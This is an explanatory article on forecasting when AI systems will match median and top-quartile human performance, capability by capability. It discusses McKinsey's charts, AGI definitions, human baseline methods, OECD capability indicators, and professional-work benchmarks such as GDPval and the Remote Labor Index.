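# Forecasting when AI reaches median and top-quartile human performance, capability by capability

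## What the forecasts say and who makes them

Capability-by-capability forecasts of human-level AI estimate the year in which machines will do one kind of thing, such as follow a spoken request, plan a delivery route or thread a needle, as well as a stated share of people do. Employers, governments and researchers use them to judge which parts of working life AI could affect, and in what order. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence instead give a single date for when machines will match people in every capability.

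The best-known forecasts come from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Its January 2017 study of automation across the world economy, *A future that works*, contains a chart that set the pattern for this kind of forecast. The chart lists 18 "human-related performance capabilities" in five groups and gives a range of years in which technology might reach the next level of human performance.

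| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensory perception |
| Cognitive | Recognising known patterns and categories; generating novel patterns and categories; logical reasoning and problem solving; optimising and planning; creativity; retrieving information; coordinating with multiple agents; articulating and displaying output |
| Language | Natural-language generation; natural-language understanding |
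| Social and emotional | Social and emotional sensing; social and emotional reasoning; social and emotional output |
| Physical | Fine motor skills and dexterity; gross motor skills; navigation; mobility |

"Coordinating with multiple agents" means working in a group, whether with people or machines. "Articulating and displaying output" covers charts, images and other results that are not ordinary language. The social and emotional group splits one skill into parts: noticing that a customer is upset, working out what to do about it, and responding in a fitting tone. Navigation means finding the way, while mobility means physically getting there, over stairs or rough ground.

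The list is uneven, with a single entry for sight, hearing and touch but eight for thinking. The grouping also varies between studies. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), McKinsey's later study of the US workforce, classes navigation as a cognitive capability, while the 2017 list classed it as physical. The change matters because the later study assigns physical work to robots and nonphysical work to software, which it calls "agents".

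### Median, top quartile and "next level"

Median and top quartile are positions in a ranking of people. If 1,000 workers are ranked by how well they understand written instructions, a machine at median human level does as well as the worker in the middle. A machine at top-quartile level does at least as well as the worker at the 75th percentile, who ranks above about 750 of the workers and below about 250.

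McKinsey rates technology on a scale with three levels: below median, median and top quartile. The "next level" is the median for a capability now below it and the top quartile for a capability now at the median, so two rows of the chart can show similar years for reaching different levels. The scale doesn't measure progress beyond the top quartile, even if the best people still beat the machine by a wide margin.

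A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the levels are. Suppose, for illustration, that the median worker correctly interprets 80 messages out of 100 and the worker at the 75th percentile interprets 84. The gap is four messages. In a skill where workers at the same two percentiles score 40 and 70, the gap is 30, but the chart would still show it as one step. The levels also depend on who is ranked. The median translation ability of all workers worldwide is much lower than that of professional translators.

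### Reading one row

Natural-language understanding, which includes comprehending the nuances of human conversation, is a good example because McKinsey later revised its forecast. In 2017 McKinsey rated technology below the human median for this capability, so the next level to reach was the median. Its experts gave 2027 as the earliest year in which a machine might understand language as well as the median person. The later end of their range represented slower progress.

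From this row, a reader in 2017 could fairly conclude that median performance was at least ten years away, and perhaps much more. McKinsey attaches no probability to either end of its ranges, so the reader could not infer that 2027 was the most likely year, or how likely AI was to reach the median by then.

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* moved the earliest year for median human performance in language understanding from 2027 to 2023. It also brought forward the dates for both the median and the top quartile across a wide range of other capabilities. The faster path therefore put language understanding at the median already, with the top quartile as the next level. The new date was an updated expert assessment, and it would take measurements to establish whether a system in 2023 understood language as well as the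 median worker.

McKinsey estimates that about 40 percent of the activities workers perform require at least a median understanding of language. When the institute changed its view of that capability, its estimate of the working time that existing technology could in theory automate rose from about 50 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. Better language skills account for most of the rise.

### Demonstration, work and use

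"AI can handle claims letters" can mean at least three things. It may be a claim about a demonstration, that a system in a laboratory read a batch of letters to an insurance company and answered questions about them correctly. It may be a claim about work, that such a system, connected to the company's records, can deal with the post as it arrives, including illegible and angry letters, with few enough errors for the company to rely on it. Or it may be a claim about use, that insurers have bought the system and it answers a real share of their mail. Each claim needs its own evidence, and years can pass between one becoming true and the next.

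McKinsey's capability dates belong near the demonstration end, as does the figure the institute builds on them, technical automation potential. This is the share of working time spent on activities that demonstrated technology could in principle perform. Yee and colleagues put it at about 57 percent of US work hours, with 44 points for agents and 13 for robots. They compared the proficiency that work tasks require with what existing technology can do, including in laboratory demonstrations. They state that the result is not a forecast of job losses.

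Even this description of the present depends on the scenario. The 57 percent comes from the "late" scenario of expert estimates, whose assumptions lean towards slower automation; the "early" scenario gives 65 percent. The European edition of McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, which covers ten countries, also reports the late scenario.

McKinsey lists three causes of delay between demonstrating a capability and automating work with it: developers need time to turn the capability into a product for a specific activity, the product has to compete with human labour on cost, and any technology takes time to spread. In 2017 McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in principle automate half of working time, but in its midpoint scenario actual automation reached half only around 2053, some 36 years later. In 2023 it estimated that technical potential was already above half and moved the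 adoption midpoint to 2045, 22 years away, with a range from 2030 to 2060. These gaps come from a model and depend on its assumptions about costs and diffusion, but they show how large an error a reader can make by mistaking a date for technical potential for a date for adoption.

In late 2025, humanoid robots were a clear example of the gap between demonstrations and large-scale use. Videos of them at work were common, but most could run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to Yee and colleagues, and an advanced, safe model cost between $150,000 and $500,000 in the United States. Large-scale adoption would need a price of roughly $20,000 to $50,000.

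Evidence about use comes mostly from surveys of organisations. McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026 received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the results, 12 percent of respondents reported that their organisations were scaling AI agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. The gap between the 12 percent and the 57 percent does not measure unused potential, because the 12 percent is a share of respondents and the 57 percent is a share of hours. "Scaling" can also cover a small or a large part of a department's work. The survey defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out several steps by itself, while Yee and colleagues use the term much more broadly, for any machine that automates nonphysical work.

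Even when AI does part of a job well in daily practice, demand for the whole job can rise. Radiologists have worked alongside image-reading AI for years, and Yee and colleagues report that their employment in the United States grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has deployed hundreds of AI models for image analysis and has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016.

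### Who else makes such dates

Other forecasters publish comparable years by other methods, and they often aim at different targets.

Some forecasts come from the people who build the technology. The research group AI Impacts has run several large surveys of researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. It asks them about single tasks, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, about whole occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and about the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because this last target includes cost, which McKinsey's capability levels do not, it is closer to practical use at work than to a demonstration of ability.

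Organisers of forecasting panels recruit people with a good record of predicting events, specialists in the field, or both, and ask them for probabilities on questions with a written rule for deciding the answer. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets anyone take part. The questions range from what AI will score on a named test by a given date to when general AI, as defined in the question, will arrive.

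A third source of dates is measurement. The evaluation organisation METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. It calls this length the system's time horizon. Extending the trend in time horizons across successive systems gives a year when AI would complete tasks that take a person a week or a month. A time horizon doesn't measure how a system would rank among workers, so converting it into "median" or "top quartile" performance requires a further assumption.

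Dates that look contradictory may be compatible because the targets differ. Machines cannot master all tasks before they master the hardest one. Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 90 percent chance of mastering each of ten tasks by 2035. The chance that they master all ten by then cannot exceed 90 percent, and if the outcomes are independent, it is about 35 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The same person can therefore consistently predict near dates for most capabilities and a distant date for the whole set. People who disagree about whether AI will reach "human level" in 2030 or 2050 often have different targets in mind.

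### The steps in making an estimate

Someone who wants to forecast when AI will reach a given level of fine motor skill, perhaps to plan a factory or a training course, first has to name the task, the level and the group of people used for comparison. Picking soft fruit and stitching a wound both need dexterity, but the median fruit picker and the median surgeon set very different standards. The forecaster then rates current systems against measured human performance on that task, under the same conditions, because an error in this starting point will make the forecast date wrong.

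Consultancies derive the years they forecast largely from expert judgement, and the dates that McKinsey published in 2017 are now old enough to check against events. Surveys, panels and measured trends provide other estimates, as long as the forecaster first adjusts their targets to match the definition of median or top-quartile performance.

AI can automate a task only once it has every capability the task requires, so a forecast for one capability may be earlier than the date the work can be automated. Stitching a wound, for example, takes sight, planning and some ability to read the patient, as well as steady fingers. Whether a forecast is precise enough depends on the decision it will inform. A fifteen-year range may be good enough for choosing which skills to teach children but useless for deciding whether to sign a five-year lease on a packing plant.

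## Defining the capability and the human level to be reached

McKinsey defines its human levels on a scale from 0 to 3 in the technical appendix to the 2017 study. Its analysts scored about 2,000 work activities by how much of each capability they need, with 0 meaning none. They scored existing technology on the same scale to compare what it can do with what the activities need. Levels 1 to 3 match the three levels of the chart, and level 3 is the top quartile of the global labour pool.

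Nobody has ranked the world's workers by creativity or navigation, so the analysts could not look these levels up. Instead, the appendix describes each level in a few words. Three of its 18 rows are shortened and paraphrased below.

| Capability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language understanding | Follows structured commands accurately | Follows nuanced conversation with moderate accuracy | Understands language to a high standard, including nuanced interaction |
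| Creativity | Ideas have some similarity to existing ones | Ideas have little similarity to existing ones | Ideas have no similarity to existing ones |
| Navigation | Uses a predefined method to map and find the way | Maps and finds the way unaided in simple surroundings | Does the same in complex surroundings |

The labels are positions in a ranking of people, but the descriptions are of kinds of task, and nothing connects the two. For example, a traveller who finds the right platform in an unfamiliar railway station at rush hour has navigated complex surroundings, which the description places at level 3. Most adults can do this, so in a ranking of workers it is an ordinary performance. A robot that did it slowly and with several wrong turns might be well below the median.

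The creativity row errs in the other direction. It describes ideas with no similarity to existing ones, which hardly any worker has, even in the top quartile, since a good recipe or advertising slogan builds on earlier ones. Yet a random string of words would easily meet the description. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), notes that people usually expect creative work to be good as well as new, and that judgements of quality are subjective and differ between fields. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate creativity and score it objectively, and they test for related abilities instead, such as switching between ways of thinking.

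For language understanding, the phrase "to a high standard" is ambiguous. Two assessors who watch the same system take the same customer call can honestly disagree, one rating it level 2 and the other level 3, and no further fact about the call would settle which is right. A forecast that machines will reach level 3 by 2035 therefore can't be definitively judged right or wrong.

The rubric's vague descriptions made it feasible to score 2,000 activities on 18 capabilities, which takes 36,000 judgements. The rubric also covers physical skills, which most later definitions leave out. It may be good enough for sorting activities into rough groups, but dating when AI reaches a given human level requires stricter definitions.

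### Who is in the ranking

The global labour pool includes farmers, drivers, nurses and programmers, so a system can rank high in it and still rank low among the people whose work it might do.

Suppose a skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across all workers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of workers score between -1 and 1. The median is then 0, and the top quartile begins at 0.67. Suppose also that scores within a profession that uses the skill every day are normally distributed, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A system that has just entered the top quartile of all workers scores 0.33 below the professional average, or 0.55 of the profession's standard deviations (0.33 / 0.6). This places it at about the 29th percentile of the profession.

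| System's level | Score | Percentile among all workers | Percentile in the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all workers | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Top quartile of all workers | 0.67 | 75 | 29 |
| Median of the profession | 1.0 | 84 | 50 |
| Top quartile of the profession | 1.40 | 92 | 75 |
| 90th percentile of the profession | 1.77 | 96 | 90 |

About 70 percent of this profession's members outperform a "top-quartile" machine. If the profession averaged 2.0 instead of 1.0, about 99 percent would.

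Comparing a machine with all workers is not useful for rare skills. Most people cannot perform surgery, so surgical skill among the world's workers is roughly zero at both the median and the 75th percentile, and any machine that could close a simple wound would be in the top quartile. The choice of comparison group matters much less for skills that nearly everyone practises, such as walking over rough ground or following a conversation.

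The right comparison group depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital deciding whether to train more medical translators needs to compare AI with medical translators. A company planning to sell a translation app to tourists can reasonably compare the app with what tourists manage on their own.

### How far the top quartile is from the median

The same arithmetic provides a check on forecast dates. If a system improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year, it covers the 0.67 standard deviations between the median and the top quartile of all workers in about 1.3 years. Progress would have to slow to about 0.03 standard deviations a year for this step to take twenty years.

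Forecasters can compare the pace they predict between the median and the top quartile with the pace of past progress. If AI took ten years to rise from two standard deviations below the human average, about the 2nd percentile, to the median, it gained 0.2 standard deviations a year. At that pace, it would reach the top quartile, which starts about 0.67 standard deviations above the median, in a little over three years. A forecaster who puts twenty years between the two levels is predicting that progress will slow to about a sixth of its former pace, and should be able to explain why.

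A long gap between the dates for median and top-quartile performance is sometimes justified. Progress may have been slow all along, perhaps because each improvement needs new hardware. At 0.05 standard deviations a year, the step from median to top quartile takes about 13 years. Human scores on the test may also be widely spread. A machine that gains three points a year crosses the four-point gap in the earlier illustration in 16 months and the 30-point gap in ten years. The higher level may also involve a different kind of task. In McKinsey's navigation row, for example, the step from simple to complex surroundings could be much harder for a machine than the distance between two human percentiles suggests.

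A chart can also span decades when nobody expects AI to reach the two levels decades apart. Suppose an expert panel forecasts that AI will reach the median between 2027 and 2045 and the top quartile between 2030 and 2052. The full range is 25 years, but the gap between the levels is three years if progress is fast and seven if it is slow. Most of the range reflects uncertainty about when AI will reach the median.

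### Skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind framework, ranks a system only against adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is "Competent" from the 50th percentile of that group, "Expert" from the 90th, "Exceptional" from the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The level below "Competent" is "Emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

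This is clearly more useful than the global labour pool for anyone interested in jobs, and the scale extends well past the top quartile. If the profession in the worked example represents skilled adults, "Expert" begins at 1.77, more than one standard deviation above McKinsey's highest level. However, the scale has no level at the 75th percentile, so a date for "Competent" or "Expert" does not translate directly into a date for the top quartile.

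The skilled group is also loosely defined. Adults fluent in English include novelists as well as people who never write anything longer than a text message. Morris and colleagues don't keep to the skilled group themselves when they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Most people are not skilled at drawing, and DALL-E 2 might have ranked much lower against working illustrators. They do call their example ratings approximate.

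The framework supplies no test either. It leaves open which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise it for treating breadth as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and propose five grades of breadth instead. A forecast about a single capability has the same problem on a smaller scale. Language understanding covers leases, jokes and instructions shouted across a building site, and someone has to decide how many of these a system may fail.

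### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead specifies tests. It defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult" and divides this into ten abilities worth 10 percent each, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this measure, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

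The great strength of this approach is that other people can repeat it. To earn full credit for arithmetic, a system needs to score more than 95 percent on a published set of school word problems. For writing, it needs at least 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study. The instructions allow a system to search the web for questions on current affairs but not for questions on common sense. Because some developers train their systems on material close to the tests, Hendrycks and colleagues also advise evaluators to rephrase questions and check whether the score holds.

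These pass marks don't correspond to a single human level, though. In physics the mark is the top grade, a 5, in two Advanced Placement exams, which American school pupils take for university credit. That grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better, but only among pupils who chose to sit the exam. The GRE essay has a different set of candidates, and the arithmetic mark is a percentage that isn't based on any group's performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, rates this definition highly for specifying its reference group precisely and testing against population norms. That rating is generous, because the group is precisely named but few of the pass marks come from measuring its members. Hendrycks and colleagues also explain that a full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything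 tested, which is more than a university degree implies.

The same 2026 comparison points out that the definition does not specify whether performance after suitable prompting is enough. The answer can change a rating by a whole level. Morris and colleagues thought that DALL-E 2, though Expert in principle, might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

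Combining abilities into one score can also hide a severe weakness. A system could score 90 percent overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalizes severe weaknesses more heavily. If nine abilities score 100 and one scores 10, the ordinary average is 91, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) is 79, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, is 53. A forecaster who combines reading, listening and conversation into "language understanding" also has to choose how to average them, and has to do so before seeing the results.

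The 2026 DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues best suits a percentile forecast. It measures a system by the share of a human sample that it outperforms, so any percentile can serve as the target. The sample is meant to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). This group is much broader than the skilled adults used in the 2023 DeepMind framework, so a system could be above the median in the newer framework and still below "Competent" in the older one.

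| Definition | People in the ranking | Levels | Physical skills | How to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Global labour pool | Median and top quartile | Included | Short descriptions and expert judgement |
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the skill | 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, then above everyone | Not required | No test proposed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Well-educated adult" | One standard, with pass marks that vary by test | Excluded | Named tests and sample questions |
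| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education or more | Any percentile | Movement counts as one form of output | Private tests taken by people and machines |

None of the three newer definitions is meant to predict automation, and Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their score does not directly predict it. A forecaster who finds McKinsey's descriptions of dexterity or mobility too vague has to write a new definition.

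### Measuring the people

A human baseline is how well people perform the same task as the AI system, measured under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. The evaluator then counts how many people the system beats.

In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to compare people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" results.

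A small human sample gives only a rough estimate of where a system ranks. If a system beats 15 of 20 people, its measured position is the 75th percentile, but the usual 95 percent margin of error is 19 points either way, so its true position could be anywhere from the 56th to the 94th. With 400 people, the margin falls to about four points. A large sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong people. Testing 400 students gives a precise estimate of how students perform, which may be of little use to someone who wants to know about claims handlers.

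Incentives matter because low effort can look like low ability. Suppose a website pays a flat fee per test, and 30 percent of participants click through at random and score below the AI system. If the system also beats 30 percent of the people who tried, it beats 51 percent of the whole sample, because it beats all of the careless 30 percent plus 30 percent of the other 70. It passes the sample's median only because the flat fee didn't reward participants for doing well.

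Time limits and repeated attempts can bias the comparison in favor of either the person or the machine. A person who gets five minutes for a problem that normally takes an hour will do worse than they would at work. A machine that solves a problem 60 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, which gives it an advantage over a person who gets only one. Burnell and colleagues note that an AI system's results can vary greatly when it repeats the same task, particularly if the task has many steps.

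Which tools people may use in the test is harder to settle, because the fairest rule depends on the question. Morris and colleagues note that comparing a self-driving car with a person driving without modern safety aids would be uninformative, since real drivers have them. By the same reasoning, a translator who uses software every day should have it in the test. But if people use AI in the test, the baseline rises with every new version of the software, and AI is partly being compared with itself. A forecast that looks twenty years ahead needs a rule about this from the start. The simplest is to measure people once, with the tools available that year, and keep that result as the baseline.

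Reports also tend to leave out the information readers need to spot such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, covers the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how the organisers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports by three AI developers from spring 2025 against this standard. It found many of the recommended details only in some places and a few in none of the reports.

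A report that meets the STREAM standard may still not support a forecast about percentiles, because STREAM lets evaluators summarize human performance with an average, which doesn't show where the top quartile begins. If scores are normally distributed with an average of 80, the top quartile begins at about 82 when the standard deviation is 3 and at about 90 when it is 15. The evaluator has to publish the distribution of scores, or at least the 75th percentile.

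### A definition that an outsider could apply

A forecast is resolvable if a third party with no stake in it could decide whether it came true. A resolvable question about language understanding might be, "In what year will an AI system first understand motor-insurance claims letters at least as well as the 75th-percentile claims handler in Britain?" The terms below are an invented example of the rules this question would need.

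| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Read 40 real claims letters with attachments and answer ten questions on each about what happened, what the customer wants and what is missing |
| People | 600 handlers with at least a year in the job, drawn at random from the staff lists of several insurers and tested once, in 2027 |
| Conditions | Six minutes a letter, with the same instructions and policy documents for people and machines; no internet, and no AI help for the people |
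| Pay | Normal wages, plus a bonus for correct answers |
| System | One fixed version with its built-in tools and no human help; the average of five complete runs counts |
| Marking | Two senior handlers mark each answer without knowing its origin, and a third settles disagreements |
| Level | The system's score equals or exceeds the 75th-percentile handler's |
| Verdict | A testing body independent of AI developers keeps the letters private, tests leading systems every year and publishes the scores |
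| Date | The year of the first passing test; "not reached" if no system passes by the end of 2040 |

Several of the rules follow Burnell and colleagues, who call for private test material, independent checks, and tests of the whole system including its tools. The human test takes four hours, so it fits in a working day. With 600 handlers, the margin of error around the 75th percentile is about 3.5 points, so a system that barely passes might be at the 72nd. Forecasters know in advance that the rule will still determine whether such a system passes.

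The definition omits phone calls, other languages and price, and a pass would not show whether insurers had bought the system. To support a claim about language understanding in general, the testing body would need similar tests for other work, perhaps tenancy agreements, medical instructions and spoken complaints, and a rule for how many a system must pass. Writing such tests is difficult even for a single trade. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* tried out tasks from occupational exams, and its experts found some task descriptions ambiguous.

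Changing one line of the table can move the forecast date by years. Using the worked example's figures, replacing claims handlers with "all British workers" would lower the pass mark from 1.40 to 0.67 standard deviations above the average worker. The forecast date would then be about a year and a half earlier if progress were 0.5 standard deviations a year, and almost fifteen years earlier if it were 0.05. Raising the level to the 90th percentile of the profession, which some forecasting panels prefer, would make the date later.

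## Rating how well current systems perform

After defining the level, a forecaster must establish where AI stands today, and any error in that rating shifts the forecast date. Suppose a system improves by 0.1 standard deviations a year and the target is the top quartile, which begins 0.67 standard deviations above the median. A system at the median would need about seven years to reach it. If an assessor rated the system as median when it was really 0.5 below, it would need about twelve. The error would be worse on McKinsey's chart, because the row would show a date for the top quartile when the next level was really the median.

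### McKinsey's starting levels in 2017

In 2017 McKinsey placed information retrieval, optimising and planning, recognising known patterns, gross motor skills and navigation in the top quartile of human performance. It rated sensory perception at the median and all three social and emotional capabilities below the median. McKinsey based each rating on performance already demonstrated in commercial products, research and development or academic work.

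This standard fits McKinsey's question of what technology could do in principle. But it also allows a single good laboratory result to set the rating for a whole capability, which is weak evidence. A robot that succeeds one time in twenty has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on its only public attempt, so at the usual 95 percent confidence, a single success rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Twenty successes in a row rule out rates below 86 percent, and it takes about 300 in a row to rule out rates below 99 percent. Even these figures assume that the laboratory reports every attempt, including failures.

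Laboratories also choose the conditions for their demonstrations, so the engineers know the floor, the lighting and the objects in advance. They tend to show the part of a capability that works best. The top rating can also combine the abilities of different robots. If one laboratory has a robot that crosses rubble and another has one that carries heavy boxes, an assessor may credit "gross motor skills" with both, even though no robot can carry a box across rubble.

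The physical ratings of 2017 look generous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. Autonomous vehicles are the exception, having been deployed at mass scale with promising early safety records. The navigation rating is easier to defend than the one for gross motor skills, since navigation software was already better than most drivers at choosing a route across an unfamiliar city. But a top-quartile rating for either skill would have been hard to justify on a cluttered building site.

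### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. The indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in each of nine domains of human ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do in the domain. The ratings below describe the best systems of November 2024.

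| Domain | Level | What held AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited perception of social cues |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | No intentions of its own, poor self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging its own knowledge |
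| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Clutter, and objects of varying shape, size and weight |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, reliable work alongside people |

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. To reach a level, AI has to consistently and reliably show most of the abilities in that level's description. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were borderline between levels 2 and 3 for language, and the experts chose level 3 because the models met most of its description.

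The vision rating shows how much this rule differs from McKinsey's. The OECD's experts sampled 120 computer-vision applications from a database of more than 600. About half performed at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts chose level 3, the highest at which they found robust performance. The three applications at level 4 would have raised the rating to 4 under a rule that counts any demonstration.

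Other domains have much less evidence. For manipulation, the assessor found 11 benchmark tasks, all including the lower levels, but no benchmark that covers levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. Few tests address social interaction in its full complexity, and none measures creativity comprehensively, so experts judge what the tests don't cover.

The same level can correspond to different human percentiles on different scales, so forecasters can't read these levels as percentiles. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators. On the manipulation scale, level 5 matches a skilled person. An AI at the human median would therefore be at level 4 for creativity, but its level for manipulation would depend on how far the median person falls short of a skilled one. The OECD wants to fix this inconsistency. It also says that every rating is a 2 or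 a 3 partly because the experts put past achievements at the bottom of the scales and unsolved problems at the top. Because the scales were built this way, a 2 out of 5 doesn't mean that AI is 40 percent of the way to human performance.

Some ratings also cover very different systems. The OECD rated creativity at level 3 because of programs such as AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games. It considers language models typical of level 2, so the 2 is the better guide to a chatbot's creativity.

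The greatest weakness of these ratings is their age. The experts were judging GPT-4o and a preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. In the meantime, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the indicators to calculate the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation requires. It finds AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from work that needs contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. That order may remain largely accurate, but any rating that is now too low makes the gap look wider than it is.

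### Tests against paid professionals

Two newer tests measure whether AI's work is as good as a professional's, instead of using levels. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average.

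Experts then compare the AI's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, winning 60 percent and tying 14 percent.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had already paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they gathered 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. They excluded physical work, work that needs direct contact with the client, and work whose success can only be judged after a long time. The average project took 29 hours and cost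 $633, though half took less than 12 hours and half cost $200 or less.

One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another wanted a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Three evaluators see the brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's version. Each judges whether the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote.

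| Date | Best system tested | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026). *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the November score, along with about 21 percent for two other leading models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system's score rose from 6 of 240 projects to 99 in about a year. If the 240 projects are a fair sample of such work, the margin of error on the latest score is about six percentage points either way, far too small to put the rise in doubt.

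Better test conditions account for part of the increase. In the first round, systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved. However, Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even with a longer time limit and more software than in the first round. Most of the later rise therefore probably came from better models and from how the testers used them, such as adding the critic.

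The choice of judge can also change the starting level. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, but it scored two new models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent where people gave 6.3 percent, and Opus 4.8 18.8 percent where people gave 8.3 percent. A judge could overrate GPT-5.5's work on a client's bathroom redesign, for example, by looking only at the attractive picture it supplied from an image generator and not opening the accompanying 3D model, which was crude and malformed. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a forecaster could use it to compare systems but shouldn't take a starting level from it.

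### Why the two tests disagree

In February 2026 the best scores were 74 percent on GDPval and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with professionals and count a tie as a success. The kind of work explains much of the difference. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing that result in text or office documents, while most Remote Labor Index projects result in visual or audio work. AI was much weaker with images, sound and 3D software than with text.

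Brand and Burnham also point to length, since the freelance projects took people about four times as long. The evidence for this is weak. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how many hours they took people, AI's success rate did not fall as the hours rose. AI still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but it finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Length may still matter in other kinds of work, including software.

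Freelance projects can also fail completely in more ways. A written report with one weak paragraph may still beat the professional's, but a client can't use a video that stops halfway. Scale Labs found poor quality in 46 percent of the failed projects it analysed, missing or unfinished parts in 36 percent, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 18 percent. In 15 percent the parts didn't match, such as a house whose design changed between views. Some projects failed in several ways, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

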